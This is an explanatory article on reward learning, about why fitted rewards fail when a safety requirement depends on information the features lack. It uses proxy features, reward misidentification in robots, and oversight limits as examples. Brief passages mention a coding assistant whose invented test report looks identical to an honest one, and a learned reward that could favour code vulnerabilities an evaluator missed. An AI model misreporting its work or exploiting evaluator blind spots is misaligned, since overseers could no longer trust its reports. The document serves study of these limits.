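# When a new safety requirement falls outside what a system's features can express

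## What does it mean for a requirement to lie outside a system's features?

Many AI systems evaluate a situation using a short list of numbers called features. A household robot may use its speed and its distance from nearby objects, and a system for grading text may use separate scores for accuracy and tone. When people want such a system to respect a new safety requirement, they usually keep the features and change how the system uses them, for instance by weighting them differently. This fails when the requirement lies outside the features, meaning that it depends on information they don't contain.

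*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that carries cups from a shelf down to a kitchen table with a laptop on it. The arm scores its motions by three features: efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. Suppose someone standing nearby also wants the arm to keep the cup away from their body, perhaps because the coffee is hot. None of the three features depends on where that person is.

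### Features, weights and span

A state s is the full situation at one moment: where the arm, the cup, the table, the laptop and the person are, and how fast the arm is moving. A feature is a quantity the system computes from the state and uses to judge it. For the cup robot, φ₁ is the squared speed of the arm and φ₂ is the distance from the cup to the table. The laptop feature φ₃ is max{0, L − distance from the cup to the laptop}, which measures how far the cup has come inside a sphere of radius L around the laptop and is zero outside it.

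Each feature has a weight, a number that sets how much the feature counts and in which direction. The reward function adds up the weighted features:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + w₃φ₃(s)

The reward for a whole motion is the sum of the rewards at each moment. Bobu and colleagues use a cost function, which the arm minimises, and reversing its signs turns it into a reward. The feature basis is the full set of features available for writing the reward, and in this example there are three. Its span is every reward that some choice of weights on those features can produce. A missing feature is a quantity that the requirement depends on but that cannot be calculated from the features in use. For the cup robot, the missing feature is the distance from the cup to the person.

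The following situations, with invented numbers and distances in centimetres, show how far a change of weights reaches.

| Situation | φ₁ (speed²) | φ₂ (table) | φ₃ (laptop) | Cup to person (not a feature) | R with w = (−1, −1, −1) | R with w = (−1, −1, −3) | R with w = (−1, 1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: low, person far away | 1 | 10 | 0 | 100 | −11 | −11 | 9 |
| B: low, person close | 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | −11 | −11 | 9 |
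| C: high, person far away | 1 | 30 | 0 | 100 | −31 | −31 | 29 |
| D: low, near the laptop | 1 | 10 | 20 | 100 | −31 | −71 | −11 |

Under the first weights, C and D tie. Tripling the laptop penalty puts D well below C, and flipping the sign on the table feature makes carrying the cup high the best option. But A and B get the same reward in every column, and would under any other weights, because their feature values are identical, even though B is the one the person objects to. The cup can even be in the same place in both if the person has stepped closer in the meantime.

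### Requirements that a richer model can express

The span contains only weighted sums, so a requirement can fall outside it and still depend on nothing but the existing features.

Objectworld, a test environment for inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward function from observed behaviour), provides a clear example. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rusu, Praturu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which coloured objects are scattered over a grid, and a cell's features are its distances to the nearest object of each colour. A cell's reward is +1 if it is within three cells of one particular colour and within two cells of another, −1 if it meets only the first condition, and 0 otherwise.

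No weights reproduce this. With one distance chosen as near, one chosen as far, and all other features equal, there are four cells: near/near, near/far, far/near and far/far. Under any weighted sum, the rewards of near/near and far/far must have the same total as those of near/far and far/near, because both totals contain the same terms. The true rewards total 1 for the first pair and −1 for the second. Even the ranking of the four cells can't be reproduced by a weighted sum.

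The distances contain everything the reward depends on, so a different function of the same features fixes the problem. In *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that takes the feature vector as input. Rusu and colleagues made the reward depend on the distance, in a curved space, between the feature vector and a learned point. On a 32-by-32 Objectworld with 50 objects, their curved models beat both the classical linear model and a neural network. However, a nonlinear reward can take any shape, and *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) warns that the number of parameters and the space to search can become very large.

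A simpler repair is often enough. For example, a weighted sum matches the Objectworld reward exactly if it includes one feature that equals 1 when the first colour is near, with weight −1, and another that equals 1 when both colours are near, with weight 2.

### Collisions

Composite features of this kind don't help the cup robot distinguish situations A and B. The two have the same values for speed, table and laptop, so they also have the same value for every product, threshold and combination of the three. They form a collision, which is a pair of situations with identical feature values that the requirement treats differently.

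Let r be the requirement, and let s and s′ be states with φ(s) = φ(s′) but r(s) ≠ r(s′). Given such a collision, no model over the features can match r on both states, because it must assign them the same value.

1. For any function g, g(φ(s)) = g(φ(s′)).
2. So g(φ) differs from r in at least one of the two states, and no g expresses r.

Here g can be any model, from a weighted sum to the largest neural network anyone has trained. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) make the same point in terms of function spaces in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*. Expressing every possible reward would take an infinite set of basis functions, so choosing a finite set of features restricts which rewards can be expressed, whatever model uses those features.

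Conversely, if a requirement r has no collisions, some function g of the features expresses it exactly. For each feature vector, g returns the value that r takes on the states sharing that vector, which is unambiguous because r has the same value on all of them. In principle, then, the presence of a collision distinguishes features that cannot express the requirement from features that only need a better function.

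In practice the line is blurrier. Suppose the arm's speed reading shifted by a billionth whenever the person came closer, by an amount that depended on the distance. Strictly speaking A and B would no longer collide, but nobody could hope to learn the function that gets the distance back. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, allow for this by setting two standards. The weaker one requires some function f that maps the robot's representation φ_R onto the human's representation φ_H. The stricter one requires a linear map F, with a small value of

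min over F of Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖²

where the sum runs over sequences of states. They use linearity as a stand-in for a mapping simple enough to learn without a large amount of human data. If the thing to recover is simply the requirement itself, Objectworld passes the weaker test and fails the stricter one. The cup robot fails both.

Summing features over a motion can also create collisions. Suppose one motion brings the cup 20 centimetres inside the laptop's sphere for a single moment, another brings it 10 centimetres inside for two moments, and their other features match. Their summed features are equal, so no function of the sums can enforce a requirement about the worst moment. A richer model can enforce it only by acting on each moment's features before they are summed, for example by heavily penalising any moment with φ₃ above 15.

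### Four faults that look the same from outside

An onlooker observes only that the arm carries hot coffee too close to a person. Four quite different faults can produce that behaviour.

The simplest case is a wrong weight. The distance to the person is among the features, but its weight is too small or has the wrong sign. Somebody needs to change the weight, either directly or by correcting the arm's motions until the learned weight changes. The set of features can stay as it is.

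The feature may instead be underspecified: the system has it, but the data don't determine its weight. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) models how this happens. A human demonstrator produces a motion τ with probability proportional to exp(Σ βᵢwᵢφᵢ(τ)), where wᵢ is the weight of feature i and βᵢ is how much attention the demonstrator pays to it. If βᵢ is zero, wᵢ drops out of the formula and every value of it fits the demonstrations equally well. Someone who doesn't care about the distance will therefore produce the same data as someone who was too busy keeping the cup upright to attend to it. More generally, infinitely many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes.

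Resolving an underspecified feature requires new data about that feature. In Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), *Asking Smarter Questions*, the robot presents pairs of motions that differ in the unsettled feature, and a person picks the better one. After five choices in simulation, this method scored 13.0% above the standard way of selecting pairs, averaged over 20 configurations. Like the arm described above, their simulated arm carries a cup past a laptop, but its features include the distance to the person. Changing the weights on their arm can therefore express "Keep the cup away from me", a requirement that lies outside the first arm's features.

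Comparisons of this kind would not help the arm with three features. When shown A and B, the person picks A. In the usual model of such choices, the probability of that answer is exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))), which is one half for every w because A and B have equal rewards. The answer therefore doesn't change the estimated weights, however many times the person repeats it.

A requirement may also depend on a quantity that the system could compute from its raw input but doesn't. In the simulator that Merker and colleagues used for their demonstrations, each moment of a motion consists of 109 numbers, including the positions of the arm's joints and of everything around the arm, such as the person. The distance to the person is a short calculation on those numbers. An arm with this input and only three features needs a new feature, which an engineer can write or a learning method can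 acquire from examples, and then a weight for that feature.

The same fault is harder to spot when a feature has the right name but computes the wrong quantity. In *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023) imagine a vase that stood on the laptop throughout training. Once the two are separated, it is unclear which one the learned feature should follow. The quantity that matters may then be missing even though the feature list looks complete. They would extend that feature's training data rather than add a new feature, because a robot that adds one at every mismatch ends up with an ever-growing list and learns spurious correlations from it.

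The problem is worst when the system's input does not contain the needed information at all. If the arm has joint sensors and fixed coordinates for the table and laptop but no camera, A and B produce the same raw input. The two-line proof then applies again with the input in place of φ, so neither a new feature nor a network trained on raw data can separate them. Bobu and colleagues state the same condition for learning straight from observations, which can capture what the human cares about only if the observations contain enough information.

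*A Study of State Aliasing in Structured Prediction with RNNs* (2019) describes an older example from McCallum. An agent in a world of three states observes only whether it faces north or south. Two of the states look the same to it, and it learns to go right whichever way it faces, which is not the best policy. To tell those states apart, such a system needs another sensor, or a memory if its earlier observations differ between them.

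### The assumption and its forms

The usual ways of adding a safety requirement assume that the requirement is already a function of the features the system computes, in a form the system allows. The meaning of this assumption depends on how the system represents what matters.

In a linear reward model, the engineer chooses new weights w′ over the same features φ and assumes that some choice of w′ makes w′·φ match the requirement. In a neural network, the engineer often changes behaviour by shifting the internal activations h along a direction v, called a steering vector, so that h becomes h + αv for some strength α. This assumes that the activations contain a direction for the requirement and that moving along it does not disturb too much else.

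Other systems first predict a fixed list of named concepts, such as "knife in view" or "person within reach", and then decide from those predictions. A new requirement becomes a new rule over the list. "Stop if a child is within reach" is easy to write as a sentence, but it can't be expressed as a rule if the list includes "person" but not "child", because a child and an adult in the same position produce the same predictions.

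A rubric is a weighted list of written criteria against which a judge model scores a response. Adding a criterion enlarges the feature basis, but the judge must still be able to compute that criterion from what it receives. If the judge receives only a coding assistant's final message, for example, it can't reliably check whether the assistant ran the tests it reports, because an honest report and an invented one can be identical word for word.

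## Why do reward models and inverse reinforcement learning take the features as given?

When the features are fixed in advance, a system only needs to learn one weight for each, and it can often do so from a few demonstrations or a few dozen comparisons. Researchers accepted fixed features in early work on inverse reinforcement learning because they could then learn a reward from so little data, and the restriction has since carried over to reward models for language models.

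### One weight per feature

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, asked which reward functions would make an agent's observed behaviour optimal. Suppose the agent moves between finitely many states, and a table Pₐ gives the probability of each move under action a. The agent's policy, or rule for choosing actions, picks action 1 in every state, which can be arranged for any policy by renumbering the actions in each state. The value V(s) is the expected sum of future rewards from state s, with each later step discounted by a factor γ below 1.

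The reward R(s) depends only on the state, so it is the same whichever action the agent takes there. Action 1 is therefore optimal exactly when it leads to states that are at least as valuable on average. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, writes this condition as

P₁V ≥ PₐV for every action a.

V equals (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix, so the condition becomes

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

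The condition is linear in R, the only unknown. Many rewards satisfy the condition, including R = 0, under which every policy is equally good. Ng and Russell chose the reward that separates the observed policy most clearly from the alternatives, and a linear program can find this reward efficiently.

So far, R is a table with one number per state, which can express any reward on states without using features. But a robot arm has infinitely many states, so for such cases Ng and Russell replaced the table with a weighted sum of k features.

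Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of k features, w₁φ₁ + … + wₖφₖ, and let Vᵢ be the value the policy would have if φᵢ were the whole reward. Then V = w₁V₁ + … + wₖVₖ, and the optimality condition becomes a set of linear constraints on the k weights. So the features were introduced as an approximation, to make the problem small enough to solve.

Once the features are fixed, there may be no useful weights that make the observed behaviour optimal. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the remedy of replacing the strict constraints with a soft penalty. If a person steers the cup in a wide arc around themselves, weights on speed, table and laptop may not explain the arc, but the method still returns the weights that violate the constraints least.

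### Matching feature totals

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) sought a policy that does about as well as an expert on the expert's unknown reward, without trying to recover that reward. They assumed the reward was R*(s) = w*·φ(s), where each feature in φ(s) lies between 0 and 1 and the absolute values of the weights in w* add up to at most 1.

For any policy π, they define the feature expectations μ(π), a list of the expected discounted total of each feature:

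μ(π) = E[Σ γᵗφ(sₜ)]

The weights don't change over time, so they can move outside the expectation:

value of π = E[Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)] = w·E[Σ γᵗφ(sₜ)] = w·μ(π)

If two policies have equal feature expectations, they therefore earn equal reward under every choice of weights. If their feature expectations differ by a distance of at most ε, their rewards differ by at most ε. An algorithm can use this to match the expert without learning what the expert wants:

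1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, as a vector of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is at most ε.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

When the algorithm stops, some mixture of the collected policies has feature expectations within ε of the expert's. The agent follows a mixture by picking one of the policies at random at the start of each run.

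The guarantee depends on moving w outside the expectation, which works only if the reward is a weighted sum of the features. Suppose one policy carries the cup a metre behind the person and another carries it past their chest, with the same speeds, heights and distances to the laptop. If the person wants a penalty of 1 for every moment the cup spends within 30 centimetres of them, the first policy might incur no penalty and the second a penalty of 20. The two policies have identical feature expectations, so an expert could demonstrate the first and the algorithm could return the second, matching the expert exactly on every total it measures.

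Abbeel and Ng do consider rewards outside the span of the features. If R*(s) = w*·φ(s) + e(s), where e(s) is the part the features leave out, the learned policy falls short of the expert by at most an amount proportional to the largest |e(s)|. With the best possible weights, this largest value is the approximation gap, which is the greatest difference in any situation between the true requirement and its best expression in the features. The guarantee weakens gradually as the gap grows, but it is of little use when the features leave out a penalty as large as everything they include.

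Their driving experiment shows how much depends on the choice of features. A simulated car drives on a highway at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other cars, and 15 features describe its situation. Five mark its position across the road, including off the road on either side, and ten mark the distance to the nearest car in its lane, in steps of one car length. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm imitated all of them, including one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. In that style, the collision feature averaged 0.117 for the human driver and 0.133 for the learned policy. In the careful style, the figures were 0 and 0.0001.

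Using ten separate features for distance was a good choice. If distance were a single feature, a policy that always keeps 20 metres from the next car would have the same expected total as one that keeps 40 metres in half the runs and crashes in the other half. With ten features, the totals differ because a collision has its own feature.

But none of the 15 features depends on cars in other lanes. Suppose a new rule requires an empty lane between the car and any car it passes. If the car is in the left lane, it breaks the rule by passing a car in the middle lane but not by passing one in the right lane. The feature values are the same in both cases, so no weights can express this rule.

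Abbeel and Ng acknowledge the assumption and call it fairly unrestrictive if the features are "sufficiently rich". At the extreme, a separate feature for each pair of state and action can express every reward. The difficulty is the amount of data. To come within ε of the expert with probability 1 − δ, their theorem asks for

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

demonstrations, which grows faster than the number of features k. One of their test worlds is a grid of 128 by 128 cells with 64 features, one for each block of 16 by 16 cells. Giving each cell its own feature would multiply k by 256 and, with δ = 0.05, the required number of demonstrations by about 440. The formula gives a number that is sufficient, and in practice far fewer demonstrations were enough. Still, the algorithm learned from fewer of them when Abbeel and Ng told it which features mattered, so engineers have a good reason to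 keep the list short.

### Changing the task by changing the weights

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, used the same algebra to let an agent switch between tasks. They write the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′ as

r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′)·w

and define the successor features ψ(s, a) of a policy as the expected discounted total of each feature when the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. These are Abbeel and Ng's feature expectations, computed from a particular starting state and action. The value of that action is then ψ(s, a)·w.

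The agent can learn ψ with any standard reinforcement learning method, treating each feature in turn as the reward. It can then evaluate the policy on a new task with one multiplication and no new experience. Suppose the cup robot has stored two policies with the following invented totals.

| Stored policy | ψ (speed², table, laptop) | Value with w = (−1, −1, −1) | Value with w = (−1, −1, −10) |
|---|---|---|---|
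| High path, clear of the laptop | (8, 300, 0) | −308 | −308 |
| Low path, past the laptop | (5, 120, 40) | −165 | −525 |

When someone raises the laptop penalty from 1 to 10, the robot can switch to the high path immediately. It can also combine its stored policies by taking, in each state, the action with the highest value under any of them. Barreto and colleagues prove that the combined policy is at least as good as every stored policy, apart from errors in the estimated values.

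They call the linear form of the reward "not restrictive" because they make no assumptions about the features φ. If one of the features is the reward itself, a weight of 1 on that feature and 0 on the others recovers it exactly. The claim is correct when the designer can choose the features after seeing the task, because every reward can be expressed with some list of features.

To define a family of related tasks, however, Barreto and colleagues fix φ and let only w vary. The same features then have to serve every task, which makes the linear form very restrictive. In a world with 100 states and four actions there are 40,000 possible transitions, so a reward consists of 40,000 independent numbers. Ten features can express only the rewards in a ten-dimensional subspace. But the rewards people care about are not spread randomly through the full space, and a well-chosen subspace may contain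 many of them.

In their own examples, the relevant quantities are known beforehand and only the importance of each one changes. An animal values water more when it is thirsty, and a factory with a stable production line faces changing prices. An unforeseen safety requirement such as "Keep the cup away from me" is different because it has no entry in w, and the stored totals don't help because ψ covers only the old features. If an engineer adds the distance to the person as a feature, the robot must first learn its expected total under each stored policy.

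### Learned features in language models

Developers of language models often use reinforcement learning from human feedback: people rank pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict the rankings, and the language model learns to score well on the reward model. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give each user h a separate reward built from shared features. For a prompt x and a response y, it is

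r_h(x, y) = φ(x, y)·w_h

These features are learned rather than written by hand. Many raters rank responses, and each ranking carries an anonymous label for its rater. Training adjusts the network that computes φ together with every rater's weights, then freezes φ. A new user ranks a few dozen pairs, and logistic regression, a standard method for predicting two-way choices, fits only that user's weights. Freezing φ is a practical necessity here because the researchers considered it infeasible to retrain all two billion parameters of their model for each of 500 users.

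They tested the design on simulated users with known tastes. Each user liked or disliked 13 properties of a response, such as its length, its share of adverbs and its share of synonyms for words in the prompt. This gives 8,192 possible users. The model did not receive the 13 properties and had to learn its own features from the rankings of 60 raters. The researchers then measured how often the model predicted the choices of 500 new users.

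| Model | Rankings from each new user | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| One reward for everyone | 0 | 62.6% |
| The same model with a new final layer for each user | 10 | 62.9% |
| Reward-feature model with 32 features | 1 | 54.8% |
| Reward-feature model with 32 features | 10 | 70.5% |
| Reward-feature model with 32 features | 30 | 76.6% |
| Reward-feature model with 32 features | 90 | 79.0% |

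The second row is the most relevant to missing features. That model also puts new weights on frozen features, but it learned its features without telling raters apart, and the new weights brought almost no improvement. Barreto and colleagues conclude that such features can't capture how users differ. They may be right, but the comparison doesn't settle it, because the model has 1,024 features and ten rankings would leave most of their weights undetermined even if the features contained everything needed to capture those differences.

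A second test used existing reward models as simulated users, which made the preferences closer to those of real people. The reward-feature model matched or beat both alternatives in most cases.

The paper also includes a bound on how far the average loss on the training data can be from the average loss over the whole population of users. Loss here is a penalty between 0 and 1 for poor predictions. With m raters who each rank n pairs, the difference is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

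(1/3m) · [g + √(g² + 18gm(A/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ).

A measures how much the loss varies between rankings by the same rater, and B measures how much the average loss varies between raters. Collecting more rankings per rater reduces A/n but doesn't change B. For example, if A = 0.08, B = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.075 when 60 raters provide 100 rankings each, and infinitely many rankings from the same 60 raters would only lower it to 0.074. With 6,000 raters providing one ranking each, it is 0.011. A developer who wants to learn features that serve a varied population is therefore better off recruiting more raters than collecting more rankings from each one.

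Neither the bound nor the experiments cover a user known to lie outside the learned span. All 500 new users had likes and dislikes over the same 13 properties as the raters, so each user was at most a new combination of those likes and dislikes. In one experiment, the new users came from a different distribution than the raters, but the two distributions differed only in the proportion of likes.

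A second bound in the paper is the loss of the best available model plus a term that shrinks as the data grow. Once φ is frozen, the best available model is the one with the best weights, and more rankings can't bring the loss below that level. A user might share the raters' tastes but also object to medical doses given without a source. If φ doesn't register sources, logistic regression can only fit that user's rankings with the features it has. If the objection matters in 2% of pairs, accuracy might fall by a point or two, which would be hard to notice when the 99% interval around the 30-ranking result is 7.9 points either way.

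Some related models are even more restrictive. Barreto and colleagues mention one by Bose and colleagues in which a user's weights must be non-negative and sum to 1. Another, by Chen and colleagues, describes each user by an ideal point that must be an average of learned prototypes. They acknowledge that the model does not extend to users whose ideal point falls outside the region between the prototypes.

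### Does a neural reward remove the problem?

Modern reward models are neural networks and don't have to be weighted sums of features, but they solve the problem only if their input contains more information than the existing features. No function of those features can distinguish two situations that have the same feature values.

A network that reads the raw state can express a new requirement about a cup and a person, as long as the state includes their positions. Bobu and colleagues accept this, but argue that such networks need a very large and varied set of demonstrations, because many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. For example, if a person shows a robot once how to keep a cup away from a laptop, the robot could equally infer that the person always keeps cups upright, or that they like curved paths.

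The data must include cases where the new requirement and other rules that fit the demonstrations call for different behavior. If the person stands to the left of the table in every demonstration, "keep the cup away from the person" and "keep the cup to the right" fit equally well. A thousand more demonstrations with the person in the same spot would not separate them, but a few with the person on the other side would. The requirement is now expressible but underspecified. This is an improvement because suitable data can fix it, though somebody has to think of collecting that data.

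Even learned features can be taken as given after training. The reward-feature model computes φ with a large neural network that reads the full text of the prompt and response, so it could in principle learn a feature for unsourced medical doses. But if no rater's choices depended on sources, nothing in training favored learning that feature, and only the 32 weights can change for the new user. Whether the model can adapt to a new requirement therefore depends less on whether its reward is neural than on which parameters can still change.

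Bobu and colleagues prefer to teach the robot each missing feature separately, before it learns how to weigh them.

### When one set of features can replace another

The methods above assume that people can see what they are judging. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) drop this assumption and derive a general condition under which a system's features can stand in for a person's.

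In this model, a person values a complete run of behaviour ξ by a weighted sum, λ(ξ)·R. Here λ(ξ) lists how strongly each feature the person cares about is present, and R contains the person's weights. But the person sees only an observation o, such as a video or a block of code, and forms a belief b(o) about the features. They therefore rate the behaviour as b(o)·R.

Their first theorem is that these ratings reveal what the person values if the true features λ(ξ) of every possible run are weighted sums of the beliefs b(o) that the person forms across all observations. If nothing is known about R in advance, this condition is also necessary. In one of their examples, an evaluator rates four blocks of code. The table shows what the evaluator believes about each block, along with ratings under two invented sets of weights.

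| Block | Vulnerability | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity | Rating with R = (−10, −2, 1, 3) | Rating with R = (10, −2, 1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The evaluator missed a vulnerability in block 4. Their ratings would be the same whether they hate vulnerabilities or love them, so a system could learn to reward vulnerabilities without contradicting any feedback. A fifth block in which the evaluator spots a vulnerability would determine the weight on vulnerabilities, even if they still miss the one in block 4, as long as the system has a correct model of what the evaluator believes.

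The second theorem compares two sets of features. Let φ(ξ) be the system's features for a run, and let β(o) be its estimate, in those same features, of what the person believes after seeing o. The system's features can replace the person's if there is a single linear map M such that

Mφ(ξ) = λ(ξ) for every run, and Mβ(o) = b(o) for every observation.

If λ(ξ) = Mφ(ξ) for every run ξ, a system with weights MᵀR gives each run the same value as the person does, because (MᵀR)·φ(ξ) = R·Mφ(ξ) = R·λ(ξ). The same step shows that these weights reproduce every rating. If the person's weights could be anything, such a map is also necessary. The theorem only requires that M exists, so nobody has to write it down. If the system's features also meet the condition of the first theorem, any weights that reproduce the ratings give the correct value for every run.

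The cup robot fails the first half of the condition, since no map M can separate its collisions.

The second half matters because a system can have every feature it needs and still learn the wrong reward, as the code example shows. Suppose the system detects the vulnerability in block 4 and assumes that the evaluator saw it too. The evaluator rated the block 3, which is what validity alone is worth, so the system gives vulnerabilities a weight of 0. If the evaluator spots the vulnerability in a fifth, otherwise identical block and rates that block −7, a least-squares fit averages the two ratings and gives vulnerabilities a weight of −5, half the true penalty.

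Lang and Forré prove their theorems but report no experiments, so whether such a map exists for any real system still has to be tested. They propose using the internal activations of a large neural network as φ, because studies have found that human concepts correspond to directions in a network's activations. They also rely on evidence from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions. These produce many features that people can interpret.

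This evidence covers concepts that researchers looked for or could recognise afterwards, whereas the theorem requires an exact map for everything the person values. To close this gap, Lang and Forré assume that the network is very capable. To estimate the person's beliefs, they suggest prompting the network to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version that might share the evaluator's blind spots. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal.

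## Why does the failure go unnoticed?

A method that fits weights to data always returns some weights, even when no weighting of the features can express the requirement. In that case, it returns the weights that come closest to the requirement on the training data. These weights look just like a correct answer, because the method has no output that means "cannot be expressed".

What counts as closest depends on the method. Least squares minimises the total squared error. Methods based on probability minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a model P_θ is from the true distribution P*:

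K(P*, P_θ) = E[log P*(x) − log P_θ(x)]

where the average is over data from P*. As *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) notes, maximum likelihood and Bayesian inference both end up at the model with the smallest divergence. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved the Bayesian case. Under conditions on the prior and the complexity of the model, the posterior (the probabilities after seeing the data) concentrates around the closest available model as data accumulate, even if the true one is not available. More data of the same kind therefore makes the method more certain of a wrong answer.

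The closest model can be good enough. For example, Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a regression that wrongly assumes bell-shaped errors can still find the right curve. But the model is closest only on the kind of data the method was trained on, and a safety requirement usually has to hold in other situations too.

### A hundred situations with the wrong feature

Suppose a person wants the cup robot to incur a penalty of 1 whenever the cup is near them. The robot can't compute that, but it has a feature that equals 1 when the cup is near the laptop and 0 otherwise. The person usually sits at the laptop, so in 100 training situations the two nearly always go together:

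| | Near the person | Not near the person |
|---|---|---|
| Near the laptop | 49 | 1 |
| Not near the laptop | 1 | 49 |

Least squares fits a constant plus a weight on the laptop feature. With a single yes/no feature, the best prediction for each group is its average, which is −0.98 near the laptop and −0.02 elsewhere. The constant is therefore −0.02 and the weight is −0.96.

The prediction is off by 0.02 in 98 situations and by 0.98 in the other two, so the mean squared error is 0.0196. The variance of the true penalty is 0.25, which gives

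R² = 1 − 0.0196/0.25 ≈ 0.92.

The laptop feature explains about 92% of the variation in a requirement that has nothing to do with laptops. If the robot treats every prediction below −0.5 as "near the person", it is right 98% of the time. The weight also looks well determined, since its usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.02 to −0.90.

The laptop is a proxy feature, meaning a feature in the basis that happens to correlate with a missing one and gets used in its place.

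Now someone moves the laptop to another part of the table, so that being near it and being near the person become independent. Each of the four combinations occurs in 25 of 100 situations. With the same weight, accuracy falls to 50%, no better than chance. R² falls to −0.92, so the predictions are worse than always predicting the average penalty.

### A planner can do worse than the average

The 50% is an average over situations, but a robot chooses which situations it gets into. Suppose it has four paths to choose from, and each metre of travel adds a penalty of 1.

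| Path | Length | Near laptop | Near person | Learned score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 m | no | yes | −1.02 | −2.00 |
| B | 1.2 m | no | no | −1.22 | −1.20 |
| C | 1.0 m | yes | no | −1.98 | −1.00 |
| D | 1.1 m | yes | yes | −2.08 | −2.10 |

The learned penalty is about right for paths B and D and wrong for A and C, so its accuracy is 50%. But the robot picks the path with the best learned score, which is A, so it carries the cup past the person on every run. The average error doesn't limit this kind of loss, because choosing the best score favors options that the learned reward overrates.

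In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in simulated robots. They labelled the better of two motions according to the true reward, trained a neural network on 52,326 such pairs, and then used reinforcement learning to maximise the reward the network predicted.

| Task | Unseen pairs ranked correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
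|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reinforcement learning itself worked, since the bad behaviour scored higher on the learned reward than the good behaviour in all three tasks. In the reaching task, where the scores were 45.0 and 3.4, the arm folded up and spun because high speed had been slightly correlated with high reward in the training data.

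In these runs, the network's input included every feature the true reward depended on. For the feeding task, Tien and colleagues also hid the information about the food from the reward model. Success fell to 4.0%, compared with 97.3% for a reward learned with that information. The robot brought the spoon close to the person's mouth but spilled the food on the way. The learned reward gave too much weight to the distance between spoon and mouth. It also gave some weight to a joint angle and two components of the arm's action, all irrelevant to the task.

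A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time even though it couldn't observe the food either. It didn't need to see the food to feed someone, as long as its training reward took the food into account.

### Uncertainty about the weights doesn't help by itself

A Bayesian method keeps a probability for every candidate set of weights, so it might seem able to express doubt when none of them fits. But the probabilities always add up to 1. Suppose there are two candidates, equally likely at the start, and the person's behaviour has a likelihood of 10⁻⁶ under one and 10⁻⁹ under the other. The posterior probability of the better candidate is

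10⁻⁶ / (10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁹) ≈ 0.999.

Dividing by the total removes all information about how well the candidates fit overall, so likelihoods of 10⁻³⁰ and 10⁻³³ would give the same posterior. Suppose a third candidate, which uses the distance to the person, would give the same behaviour a likelihood of 0.5. If the robot had included it with an equal prior, the posterior of the earlier favourite would be about 0.000002.

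A likelihood of 10⁻⁶ can come from a good model as well as a bad one. Any particular sequence of 20 fair coin tosses has a probability of about one in a million under the correct model of the coin. To tell them apart, the robot would have to check whether the likelihood is unusually low for data that the candidate would generate. Ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't include that check.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, make the same point about robots that learn from physical corrections: such robots ask which hypothesis is correct, but not whether any of them is. They give the example of a person who pushes an arm away from their body when the arm has no feature for that distance. A common learning rule updates the weights θ by

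θ′ = θ − α(Φ(pushed path) − Φ(planned path)),

where Φ is the total of each feature along a path, α is the learning rate and the weights are costs. Suppose the push moves the cup 30 centimetres further from the person and also happens to lower it by 2 centimetres for ten moments. The total distance to the table falls by 20. With α = 0.01, the cost weight on that distance rises from 1 to 1.2, so the robot learns to carry the cup closer to the table. The 30 centimetres don't enter the calculation. If the push had left all the known features unchanged, the robot would have learned nothing and gone back to its old plan. Neither outcome produces an error message.

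Asking the person more questions doesn't help either if the questions only cover a given list of candidate features, as in Merker and colleagues' method.

The posterior's stated precision can also be wrong. According to *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, when the model is wrong, a region that should contain the right value 95% of the time may contain it at a very different rate, even if the model can identify the quantity of interest.

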